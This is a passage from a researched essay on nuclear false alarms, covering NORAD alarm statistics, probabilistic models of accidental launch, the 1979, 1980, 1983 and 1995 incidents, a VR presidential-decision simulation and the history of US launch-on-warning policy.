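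Bernard Bereanu, whose work Marsh reviewed, modelled a more extreme version in which the American and Soviet warning and launch systems formed one connected machine. A false alarm on one side would automatically set off a launch, which would then set off the other side's warning and launch systems. Marsh objected that people assess the data at every step and that separate computers handle warning and launch. This is a good objection to an automatic chain, but not to Phillips's sequence, which depends on people making reasonable decisions.

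In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a report for RAND, Barrett warns of one-sided crises, in which one government fears an attack while the other believes that relations are normal. The second government has no reason to postpone an exercise or a missile test, even though its rival may be judging every signal by crisis standards.

### Seven years of alarm counts

The models depend heavily on a small set of figures that NORAD released in the 1980s, which Marsh reproduced for 1977 to 1983. The middle column gives the number of conferences that officers called to evaluate possible threats, and the last gives the number of Threat Assessment Conferences.

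| Year | Routine conferences | Possible threats | Threat assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh gave reassuring explanations for the sixfold rise in possible threats. NORAD was still calibrating and testing new, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The fall in threat assessments to zero may also reflect a change in procedure. In all six cases, the sensor sites reported seeing no launch. By the time Marsh wrote, NORAD would probably have stopped the process at that point and looked for a fault in its own equipment.

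In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate the danger in a long crisis. In their model of the warning sequence, a state had almost no time to decide unless it adopted launch on warning. They found evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. They calculated that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

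That figure is the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm once a long crisis has begun. Barrett and colleagues note that Wallace and his co-authors did not estimate how likely a crisis was, and described the result as an unresolved alarm that would put a leader under great pressure to launch. The chance of a launch would be lower than this figure if leaders sometimes refused. The illustrative case above gives almost the same result, 49%, with 100 alarms a year and five minutes to resolve each one, so the estimate doesn't require extraordinary inputs.

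The illustrative case relies on a broad definition of a false alarm. Marsh criticised an earlier study by two of the same authors, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. NORAD used the term only when its displays showed missiles heading for territory it defended. She also objected that they treated retaliation as automatic once the deadline had passed. If only one in ten of the alarms in the illustrative case could be mistaken for an attack, the chance of an unresolved alarm during the crisis would fall from 49% to about 7%. Her narrower definition is clearly better for peacetime. The choice is harder for a crisis, when commanders might take seriously a signal they would normally dismiss.

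Marsh got a far more reassuring result for peacetime by calculating how often two sensors would give false alarms at the same time. She assumed one serious false alarm a year across all sensors. A mistaken launch against an apparent ICBM attack would require a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlapped for at least three minutes. If the alarms were independent, this would happen about once in 19,467 years. If a state would launch on a single sensor's report, however, she thought the president could face the decision to launch nearly once a year.

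Requiring two kinds of sensor is therefore very valuable, but the figure of 19,467 years holds only if their false alarms are independent. If there were one false alarm a year, and one in 100 had a cause that affected both sensors or the equipment that combines their data, a false double warning would occur about once a century.

Barrett points out that a second sensor cannot screen out a fault outside the sensors, such as the faulty computer chip that generated a false warning at NORAD in 1980, or a real rocket that looks like an attack to both satellites and radars. His example of such a rocket is an American ICBM carrying a conventional warhead, which Russian officers might mistake for a nuclear one.

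He also imagines a sequence of unrelated events that seem to confirm each other. Russia has lost one warning satellite, and a radar is failing its tests. A remaining satellite detects flares near American missile fields, which could be launches, fires at gas facilities or sunlight on clouds. Orbital debris then destroys that satellite before anyone can check. The debris strike and the flares are unrelated, but together they resemble an attack that began by blinding Russia's warning system. Losing the satellite also removes the quickest way to resolve the alarm, so the average resolution time rises just when officers need it to be short.

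### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett and colleagues went further than Wallace and tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It starts with the accident, in this case a mistaken launch, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

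In this tree, a mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, a decision to take it to the national leader, and the leader's decision to fire. The alarm can come from an ordinary sensor error or from a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like a strike by the other country. During a crisis, it can also come from a lower-level alarm that officers fail to resolve in time. Each type of alarm occurs at random, at its own average rate. Multiplying that rate by the chance of each later step gives the expected number of mistaken launches a year from that type.

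Since most of the inputs were uncertain, the researchers gave each one a range:

- The most likely yearly chance of a US-Russia crisis was 2%, based on counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. The range ran from zero to 6%, and a crisis lasted 13 to 30 days.
- The yearly number of lower-level alarms in each country was one of NORAD's seven annual counts, from 43 to 255. The number of serious alarms was zero or two.
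- Lower-level alarms took between one and six minutes to resolve on average, and most likely 3.5.
- The share of alarms that looked like an ICBM attack, as opposed to a submarine attack, could be anything from none to all.
- If a false alarm reached the leader during a crisis, the chance of a launch could be anything from zero to 100%, with every value equally likely. In calm periods it averaged one in three.

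They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing a value for each input from its range. The median result was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch each year. The mean was 2%, higher than the median because a minority of runs gave much larger risks. Nine in ten results fell between 0.02% and 7%.

If the yearly risk stayed constant for 40 years, the chance of a mistaken launch over the whole period would be less than 1% at the bottom of this range, about 30% at the median, and about 95% at the top.

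When the researchers assumed that leaders never believed an alarm in calm periods, the median fell to 0.003 and the mean to 0.01. Crises therefore accounted for about half of the mean risk in the main version, although the average inputs put the two countries in a crisis only about 0.16% of the time. Terrorism contributed little. In the main version, a median of 0.0006 false alarms a year reached a leader because of terrorist attacks, compared with 0.01 because of ordinary errors. The researchers cautioned that they had assumed terrorists would not time an attack for a crisis, which a determined group might do.

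### What the deadline adds and what the alarms add

Barrett and colleagues used the same model to roughly separate the two causes by changing them one at a time. They first assumed that each country kept its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that submarine-launched missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs. This lengthens the deadline without changing how many alarms occur or how long they take to resolve.

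They then imagined that one or both countries spent half their time at a lower level of alert, an idea from the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig. They assumed that no false alarm could lead to a launch during those periods and that the other country could not tell when those periods occurred. This makes half of the alarms harmless but leaves the deadline unchanged the rest of the time. The table gives the median yearly risk.

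| Measure | No change | One country acts | Both countries act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant submarines, main version | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Distant submarines, launches only in crises | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Half-time lower alert, main version | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Half-time lower alert, launches only in crises | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Moving both countries' submarines farther away removes about two-thirds of the median risk in the main version of the model, and about nine-tenths in the version where leaders launch only in crises. Lowering the alert level half of the time removes about half of the risk, because it makes half of the false alarms harmless. So in this model, the short flight times of missiles from nearby submarines add more danger than half of all the false alarms do.

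This follows from the formula. With the most likely crisis values for Russia, an alarm that looks like an ICBM attack leaves 16 minutes and takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, so about one in 100 outlasts the deadline. An alarm that looks like a submarine attack leaves almost no time, so nearly all such alarms outlast it. But the benefit of moving the submarines depends on how many false alarms look like submarine attacks, and the researchers had no data on that. They also warned that a country might take advantage of the other's belief that its submarines were far away and launch a surprise attack from close by.

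Reducing the number of false alarms helped less than it should have, partly because of how the model handles events that have never happened. No American alarm is known to have gone from a Threat Assessment Conference to the president. To estimate the chance that the next one would, the researchers started with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from zero to one as equally likely before the record is considered. If n alarms have occurred and none has gone further, this method gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next one.

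If two serious alarms occur each year for 37 years and none reaches the president, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1 in 76, so the expected number reaching the president is 0.026 a year. With only one alarm a year, the chance is 1 in 39, and the expected number is still 0.026. The estimate hardly changes because fewer alarms also provide less evidence that officers stop them. This method is a fair way to express ignorance, but it is of little use for predicting what better sensors would achieve. The simpler formula, in which halving the number of alarms halves the danger, is more useful for that.

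### How much weight the model can bear

The uniform prior has its largest effect on the leader's decision. In the model, a leader who receives a false alarm during a crisis has, on average, a 50% chance of launching. In calm periods, the average is one in three because the researchers counted one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, after which Russia did not fire. Both figures may be far too high. If the true chance in a crisis were 5%, the risk from false alarms during crises would be a tenth of the estimate. Barrett and colleagues conceded that uniform distributions probably exaggerated some of their inputs.

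The alarm counts are another weakness. They are more than 40 years old, and NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s. They also reflect the procedures of the time, as Marsh's explanation of the threat assessments suggests. The researchers assigned a three in seven probability to a rate of two serious alarms a year, but NORAD changed the practice that produced that rate before its figures ended.

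They also assumed that Russian procedures resembled American ones. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives good reason to doubt this. In the Soviet system, a validated alarm would lead to a conference of the top leaders, who could issue a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a sensor error alone would not have led to a launch.

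If Russia still works this way, the model overstates the risk by a lot, probably by more than half, because it gives Russian leaders the shorter decision times. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably the same today, but he accepts that it may have changed. He also accepts that the system could always technically launch on warning and that Russia's current doctrine explicitly allows this. His account relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents are available. His account justifies lowering the Russian part of the estimate but not removing it.

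Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The researchers treated false alarms and crises as unrelated, although forces on alert in a crisis create more activity for sensors to misread. They also left out many routes to war, two of which Barrett later described. In one, a conventional war damages command posts or warning systems, and the victim believes that a nuclear attack is next. In the other, a false indication of attack sets off Russia's "Dead Hand", a system meant to allow a launch after the leadership has been killed. Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever operated it without a human decision, so this second route is less likely than it would be if the system were fully automatic.

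The original 2013 study suggested that a crisis between the United States and Russia might be less likely than it had been during the Cold War, and that its estimate of that likelihood was probably too high. Russia has since annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine, which makes this reassurance less convincing.

Decades without a mistaken launch rule out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. The researchers counted 37 years from 1975 and calculated that a constant yearly risk above 0.08 would be hard to reconcile with that record, using the usual 95% standard. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit to about 0.06, which is below the top of their range. The chance of no launch in those 51 years would be 63% if the yearly risk were 0.009, and 99% if it were 0.0002. We therefore can't use the record to distinguish between these two risks, even though one is 45 times the other.

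The researchers advised readers to put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends. This is sensible because the model strongly supports the claim that time matters but gives much weaker support to any particular yearly probability.

### Other estimates

Near misses can teach us about an accident before it happens. Hellman compares them with the record of the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tyres had failed far more often than those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Engineers could have seen that tyre failures and punctured tanks were common before these ever led to a fire and a crash.

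Hellman, using a simpler method than a fault tree, puts the chance that deterrence fails at roughly 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would have a better than even chance of experiencing a nuclear war over an 85-year life. His figure isn't independent support for the median of 0.009, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from his earlier work. He was also estimating the risk of war from all causes. If both figures were exactly right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the danger and deliberate escalation for almost none, which is hard to believe.

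In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayesian reasoning to estimate that the expected probability of nuclear war over a 66-year period was more than 50%, or slightly more than 1% a year if spread evenly. This estimate includes crises and conventional wars that escalate, as well as accidents and misperceptions, so it cannot be compared directly with an estimate for false alarms alone.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) declined to estimate the probability of nuclear war because doing so would have required considerable guesswork. Their paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, sets out 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin and collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Experts disagree about how close these incidents came to war, and some believe that none since 1945 came close. Two of the three researchers had helped build the 2013 model, which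 makes their caution more significant.

None of the false-alarm models above includes China. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, argues that China's emerging ability to launch on warning creates new ways that false signals, malfunctions and rushed misreadings could cause escalation. Outsiders don't know how many false alarms the Chinese system produces or how quickly its officers resolve them. NORAD's count of possible threats rose while it was calibrating new sensors. Something similar may happen with China's young system, whose crews have had less practice at telling an error from an attack.

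## What do past false alarms and simulated ones show?

In the four best-known false alarms of the missile age, officers recognised the error before any leader had to decide whether to launch. The time they had to spare varied widely, and accounts disagree about how serious the alarms were. We can learn little from these alarms about how a leader would decide under a deadline, because none is known to have reached that point. The most direct evidence comes from a virtual-reality simulation in which about two-thirds of the people playing the president launched nuclear weapons.

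### Two American alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). The sensors had detected nothing, and simulated data had got into the live warning computer by mistake. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, called it test data, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a realistic training tape.

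Officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. PBS reports that within minutes they had reviewed the raw satellite data, checked the radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. According to the National Security Archive, however, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". If so, the alarm lasted more than eight minutes, and NORAD, which was responsible for judging the warning, was wrong about it for part of that time. Even then, nobody called the Missile Attack Conference that would have brought in the president.

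The alarms of 1980 came from one faulty chip. The fullest account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). NORAD constantly sent messages to the other main command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, and when it failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos at random.

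The fault first appeared on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. It lasted six seconds, and officers recognised it as an anomaly and took no action. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts, so its staff could not see the error.

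The duty controller at Strategic Air Command sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then the screens showed ICBMs, and the Pentagon's command centre began to receive reports of submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had dismissed the data within minutes. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the attack shown differed from one command post to another.

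The episode still lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Pentagon. Its duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference to end the episode and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, as was normal procedure, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, once received a 3 a.m. phone call warning of an incoming nuclear attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The time of the call is consistent with the false alarm of 3 June.

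Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had already changed the software to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error. Officers did not escalate this alarm to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts of the June alarms differ in places. According to the White House memo, written on the afternoon of 6 June, "some" crews went to their aircraft that day, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that Strategic Air Command had sent them all.

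### A Soviet alarm and a Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The computer classified this as a missile attack. According to Podvig's review of Soviet and Russian incidents, it appears to have automatically sent the alarm up the whole chain of command to the General Staff.

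Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the satellite command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellite images did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported that he judged the alarm false. He later explained that he thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and did not expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also had reason to doubt the system, which had entered service less than a year earlier. An official investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

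The 1995 alarm was set off by a real rocket, which a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected on 25 January as it climbed from northern Norway. The rocket carried instruments to study the upper atmosphere and was much larger than anything previously launched from the site. According to Blair and colleagues, one rocket was enough to cause alarm because a missile from an American submarine in those waters could have dropped eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. When the rocket's stages separated, it also began to look like several missiles. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that it would come down far out at sea.

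Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. The Interfax news agency added to the confusion that day by reporting that Russian missile defences had intercepted the rocket, although Russia had none in the region. It withdrew the story about an hour later.

How far the alarm went is disputed. Blair and colleagues write that President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers while holding the "nuclear briefcase", the terminal for authorising a launch, and that this was its first activation in an emergency. Yeltsin said much the same the next day. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it. He also cites some evidence, from a 2014 message by Blair himself, that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Podvig's version seems more likely. If it is right, the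 eight minutes measure how long officers took to identify a rocket, not how long a president spent weighing a launch.

### The minutes compared

The table compares the time taken to resolve each alarm with the time a leader would have had to order a launch before impact. For the first three alarms, the available time is estimated as the flight time used earlier, minus two minutes for detection and seven for sending the order and getting the missiles clear. This assumes that Soviet crews needed as long as American ones. The figure for 1995 comes from Blair and colleagues.

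| Alarm | Minutes to resolve | Minutes available | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | "Within minutes" (PBS); more than 8 (National Security Archive) | 16 to 21 for ICBMs | Threat Assessment Conference |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A few to reject the data; about 30 to end the episode | 3 to 6 for nearby SLBMs; 16 to 21 for ICBMs | Threat Assessment Conference; bomber engines started; command aircraft took off |
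| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | At least a few; no firm figure | 16 to 21 for ICBMs | Automatic alarm probably reached the General Staff |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | About 8 | A few more than 8 | Alarm reached a Moscow command centre; use of the briefcase disputed |

Judged by timing alone, the false alarm of June 1980 was the worst, because it lasted longer than the submarine missiles that first appeared on the screens would have taken to arrive. This mattered little because officers stopped believing the data early on. But a leader who wanted to know the cause before dismissing the warning would have run out of time, since finding the faulty chip took days.

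A less famous Soviet alarm was an even closer call. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East put its combat computer into training mode to show a visiting senior party official how it worked. The commander had not told his superiors, and the simulated missile attack from China set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. Podvig reports that the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.

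RAND thought the Minuteman force would also need seven minutes to reach safety after the president decided to launch. A government that followed American procedures and was determined to launch before impact would therefore have had to decide at about the moment the alarm was cancelled. Soviet leaders were not under this pressure, because their plans in the 1970s called for absorbing an attack before retaliating. They did not start the retaliatory launch procedure.

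### Luck or a working system?

Two theories of accidents lead to different readings of this record. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually fail badly, however careful their operators. He blamed complexity, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling, meaning that one fault leads to the next before people can step in. "High reliability" theorists argue instead that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely for a very long time if its leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes.

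Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the hopeful theory to do well because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but concluded that Perrow's explained the evidence better. He found many dangerous incidents, and argued that backups can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

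The alarms fit that argument well, because they came from procedures and data meant to make warning systems more reliable. Messages sent to check that the warning lines worked caused the false alarm of June 1980. Training or test data caused the alarms of 1978 and 1979. A Soviet alarm in March 1979 began when a computer processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real.

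NORAD was also inconsistent in learning from its errors. Its staff saw the faulty chip's first error on 28 May and did nothing, and their first repair did not prevent the third. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment might generate false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. Several years after the alarms, the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring.

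Another reason to credit luck is that no single check exposed all the errors, and a check that worked for one alarm might have failed for another. Petrov distrusted a warning of only a few missiles, but the 1979 display showed 1,400. Comparing the screens with the raw sensor data showed that the American alarms were false, but it would have helped less in 1995, when the radar was tracking a real rocket.

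Hart and Goldwater disagreed, writing that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people caught the machines' errors, and that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution that crews could reverse, and many more steps separated it from an attack. In a memo quoted by Time, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, likewise assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. He also told Carter that he considered the situation very serious, which is consistent with that assurance if he trusted the officers more than the computers.

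The backups helped officers see that the direct data did not support the processed warning, because satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. The military also learned some lessons. NORAD (1980) spent four months investigating the 1979 alarm with a board that worked like an aircraft accident inquiry. After June 1980, engineers changed the format of the line-check messages and added a display of NORAD's outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct and processed data before alerting the bombers.

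Podvig makes a similar case for the Soviet alarms. He calls the danger in 1983 "somewhat exaggerated" and thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever Petrov reported. If they had believed it, they could only have asked the leadership for the preliminary command, which made a launch order possible but did not give one. He also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about 30 command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which is only partly reassuring.

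Podvig and the senators have the stronger case that these alarms did not nearly cause a launch, since no account shows anyone preparing to fire a missile. But the reasons Podvig gives for why the Soviet Union stayed safe make the record a poor guide to the future. Besides the plan to wait for explosions, he cites the warning equipment's poor reputation and the belief that nuclear war would follow a long crisis, which made a sudden attack in peacetime hard to believe.

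Those protections can disappear. Russia's published policy now allows a launch on warning, and Podvig thinks that adopting that posture in practice would definitely increase the danger of false alarms. In a crisis, an attack would start to seem possible. Better sensors should produce fewer false alarms, but officers may then be more likely to believe the ones that remain. Podvig also accepts that nuclear command systems seem complex and tightly coupled enough for the kind of accident Perrow describes.

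Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data. Officers who become good at dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one, a problem that neither theory fully accounts for.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Officers stopped all of these alarms, so the last safeguard, the leader's own judgement, is almost untested. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg built a simulation to study that judgement. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that holds the president's authentication codes.

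In a virtual-reality simulation, a participant plays the president, who hears an alarm and goes to a secure room. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a digital clock there counting down from 15 minutes. In a Guardian reporter's account, reprinted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, and officers believe with high confidence that they are heading for the United States, most likely for the ICBM silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the war plans has been trained to say nothing. The president can decline to launch or choose among three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between 5 million and 45 million people according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a summary from Kütt's institute.

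Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, often escalating the conflict, even when advisers warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The researchers concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would meet basic expectations of rational decision making during an attack.

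An earlier showing at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020 produced a similar pattern among people closer to power. More than 100 officials, diplomats and security experts took part, according to the neuroscientist Moran Cerf in The New European's *The brain and the bomb*. He recalled that the vast majority launched because they felt doing nothing would be a failure. Many did so within five minutes, although they gained nothing by deciding early and could have used the other ten minutes to ask questions.

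Barrett and colleagues assumed an average 50% chance of launch when a false alarm reaches a leader in a crisis. If leaders behaved like these participants, that assumption would not be too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because the simulation presents the attack as probably real. A president who saw contradictory data, as the officers did in June 1980, might well be more cautious.

The two-thirds figure has other weaknesses. The project's public descriptions give no sample size, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. They also differ on the time allowed. Riles gives seven or eight minutes, while others give 15. Volunteers know that nobody will die, and some may launch to see what happens. Global Zero, a disarmament group that supported the project, wants to end launch on warning and used the simulation to argue for that in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience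 Nuclear Crisis in VR*. None of this makes the result wrong, and outsiders should be able to check it. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and interviews in a public archive, with release set for December 2025.

Cerf says that presidents are supposed to rehearse the procedure every three months but don't. A real president might therefore know little more about it than a well-read volunteer, which weakens the objection that students are poor stand-ins for presidents.

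A harder problem is that the reported results do not compare people who had 15 minutes with people who had an hour or a day. They show that many people launch under a deadline, but not how many launch because of it. The Munich results suggest that the deadline is only part of the explanation, since people who used a third of their time did not run out of it, though they may still have felt rushed.

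The way advisers present the choice also affects the decision. In a later survey experiment, Weiner and her colleagues gave some people a list of strikes and others the same list with an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that such people want to refuse but don't think of it unless the option is listed. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, report the same pattern and recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options.

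Offering more strike options may make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Some people who refused to use a nuclear weapon when offered one strike changed their minds when offered a larger and a smaller one, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The scenario involved no incoming missiles, so the finding applies only loosely to decisions made after a missile warning. It still raises a concern about the Pentagon's current plan to give the president more nuclear options.

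## What does deterrence gain from being able to launch before impact?

Launching before impact saves missiles in silos from an attack that could destroy most of them. How much this adds to deterrence depends on what else would survive. In the example below, a Russian attack leaves the United States with about 16 of its 400 silo-based missiles, but also with 720 to 900 warheads on submarines at sea. The option therefore adds fairly little to American deterrence as long as the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. Russia keeps more of its warheads on land, so it has more to gain.

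### Why an attacker might hesitate

A silo cannot move, so an attacker can plan a strike on it years ahead. The strike achieves little if the missile has already left. In 1970 Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation to arms talks with the Soviet Union and later defence secretary, argued that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the Minuteman force "relatively risky and unattractive", according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union would use its best warheads on empty silos while the American missiles were on their way to Soviet targets.

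Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, reasoned in much the same way, though he said he was not advocating the policy. He thought Soviet leaders would be able to see that the Minutemen could launch in time, and that this might stop them from striking first. He also wanted the president to have an alternative to waiting and then using whatever was left. One possibility was to fire 200 to 300 Minutemen at military targets away from cities.

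A government can get some of the deterrent benefit just by leaving its enemy unsure whether it would launch in time. Suppose 16 missiles survive if the defender waits and all 400 escape if it launches. An attacker who puts the chance of a prompt launch at q should expect to face 400q + 16(1 − q) missiles. At q = 10% that is about 54 missiles, more than three times as many as if the attacker were certain that the defender would wait. At 50% it is 208.

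At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing about whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". That year Builder and his colleagues at RAND recommended developing the technical ability to launch under attack for its deterrent value, but advised against announcing a policy. The Air Force wanted to demonstrate the ability by firing a Minuteman from California when a satellite detected a launch, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the demonstration.

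The remaining argument for launching before impact is that an attack that killed the president and cut communications might leave hundreds of weapons intact with nobody able to use them. An early launch gets the order out while somebody can still give it. This argument applies to submarines as well as silos, so showing that many warheads would survive does not rebut it.

### From McNamara's refusal to the war plan

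Officials were weighing these arguments before the United States had many missiles. In 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire missiles before an attack destroyed them. National Security Council planners were more doubtful the following year. Since nobody could call back a missile after launch, they judged it "essential" not to fire one on a false warning.

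McNamara angrily ruled out launching on warning and preferred to build missiles that could survive an attack. In August 1962 he rejected the Air Force's plan for warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important to him.

His solution looked weaker as Soviet missiles improved. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to a pindown attack on the silo fields, but politically unacceptable. A year later opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning as another way to save the Minutemen. A White House briefing paper called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible". Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, although the paper's forecast for a new satellite was only about one false alarm a year.

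Even officials who worried that the Minuteman missiles were vulnerable disliked the idea of launching them on warning. Paul Nitze, a hawkish member of the same arms-talks delegation as Brown, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but accepted that the missiles' vulnerability might force the United States into it. K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff objected to Brown's argument because the posture might push one side to act hastily in a crisis. Brown himself wanted the United States to be able to launch on warning, but did not necessarily want a doctrine of doing so.

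As defence secretary under President Carter, Brown supported putting the option into the war plan. A Pentagon study in 1978 had found that it might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders very uncertain about a first strike, but rejected it as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. The president and every potential successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly, and authority would have to pass between them within minutes if communications failed. A later review of nuclear targeting described launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence".

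Planners put a Minuteman-only option into the war plan on 1 October 1979, earlier than the review's expected date of 1981 or 1982. The option began as a way to save vulnerable missiles, but Strategic Air Command had persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not achieve the plan's objectives. During the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles, even though those weapons could have waited.

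William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, wanted the option cancelled almost as soon as it appeared. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. The planned targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty and some conventional forces, so the strike would do little useful damage and might still provoke a major response. If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second. Odom wrote a memo urging Brzezinski to raise this with Brown, but Brzezinski probably did not pass it on.

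Targeting empty silos was the most serious flaw for deterrence, because an attacker loses nothing when they are destroyed. Planners could have chosen other targets. The targeting review had recommended striking a broad set of military and command targets while killing as few civilians as possible, but many of these targets were near Soviet cities. Threatening more of what Soviet leaders valued would also have made it harder to keep the war limited.

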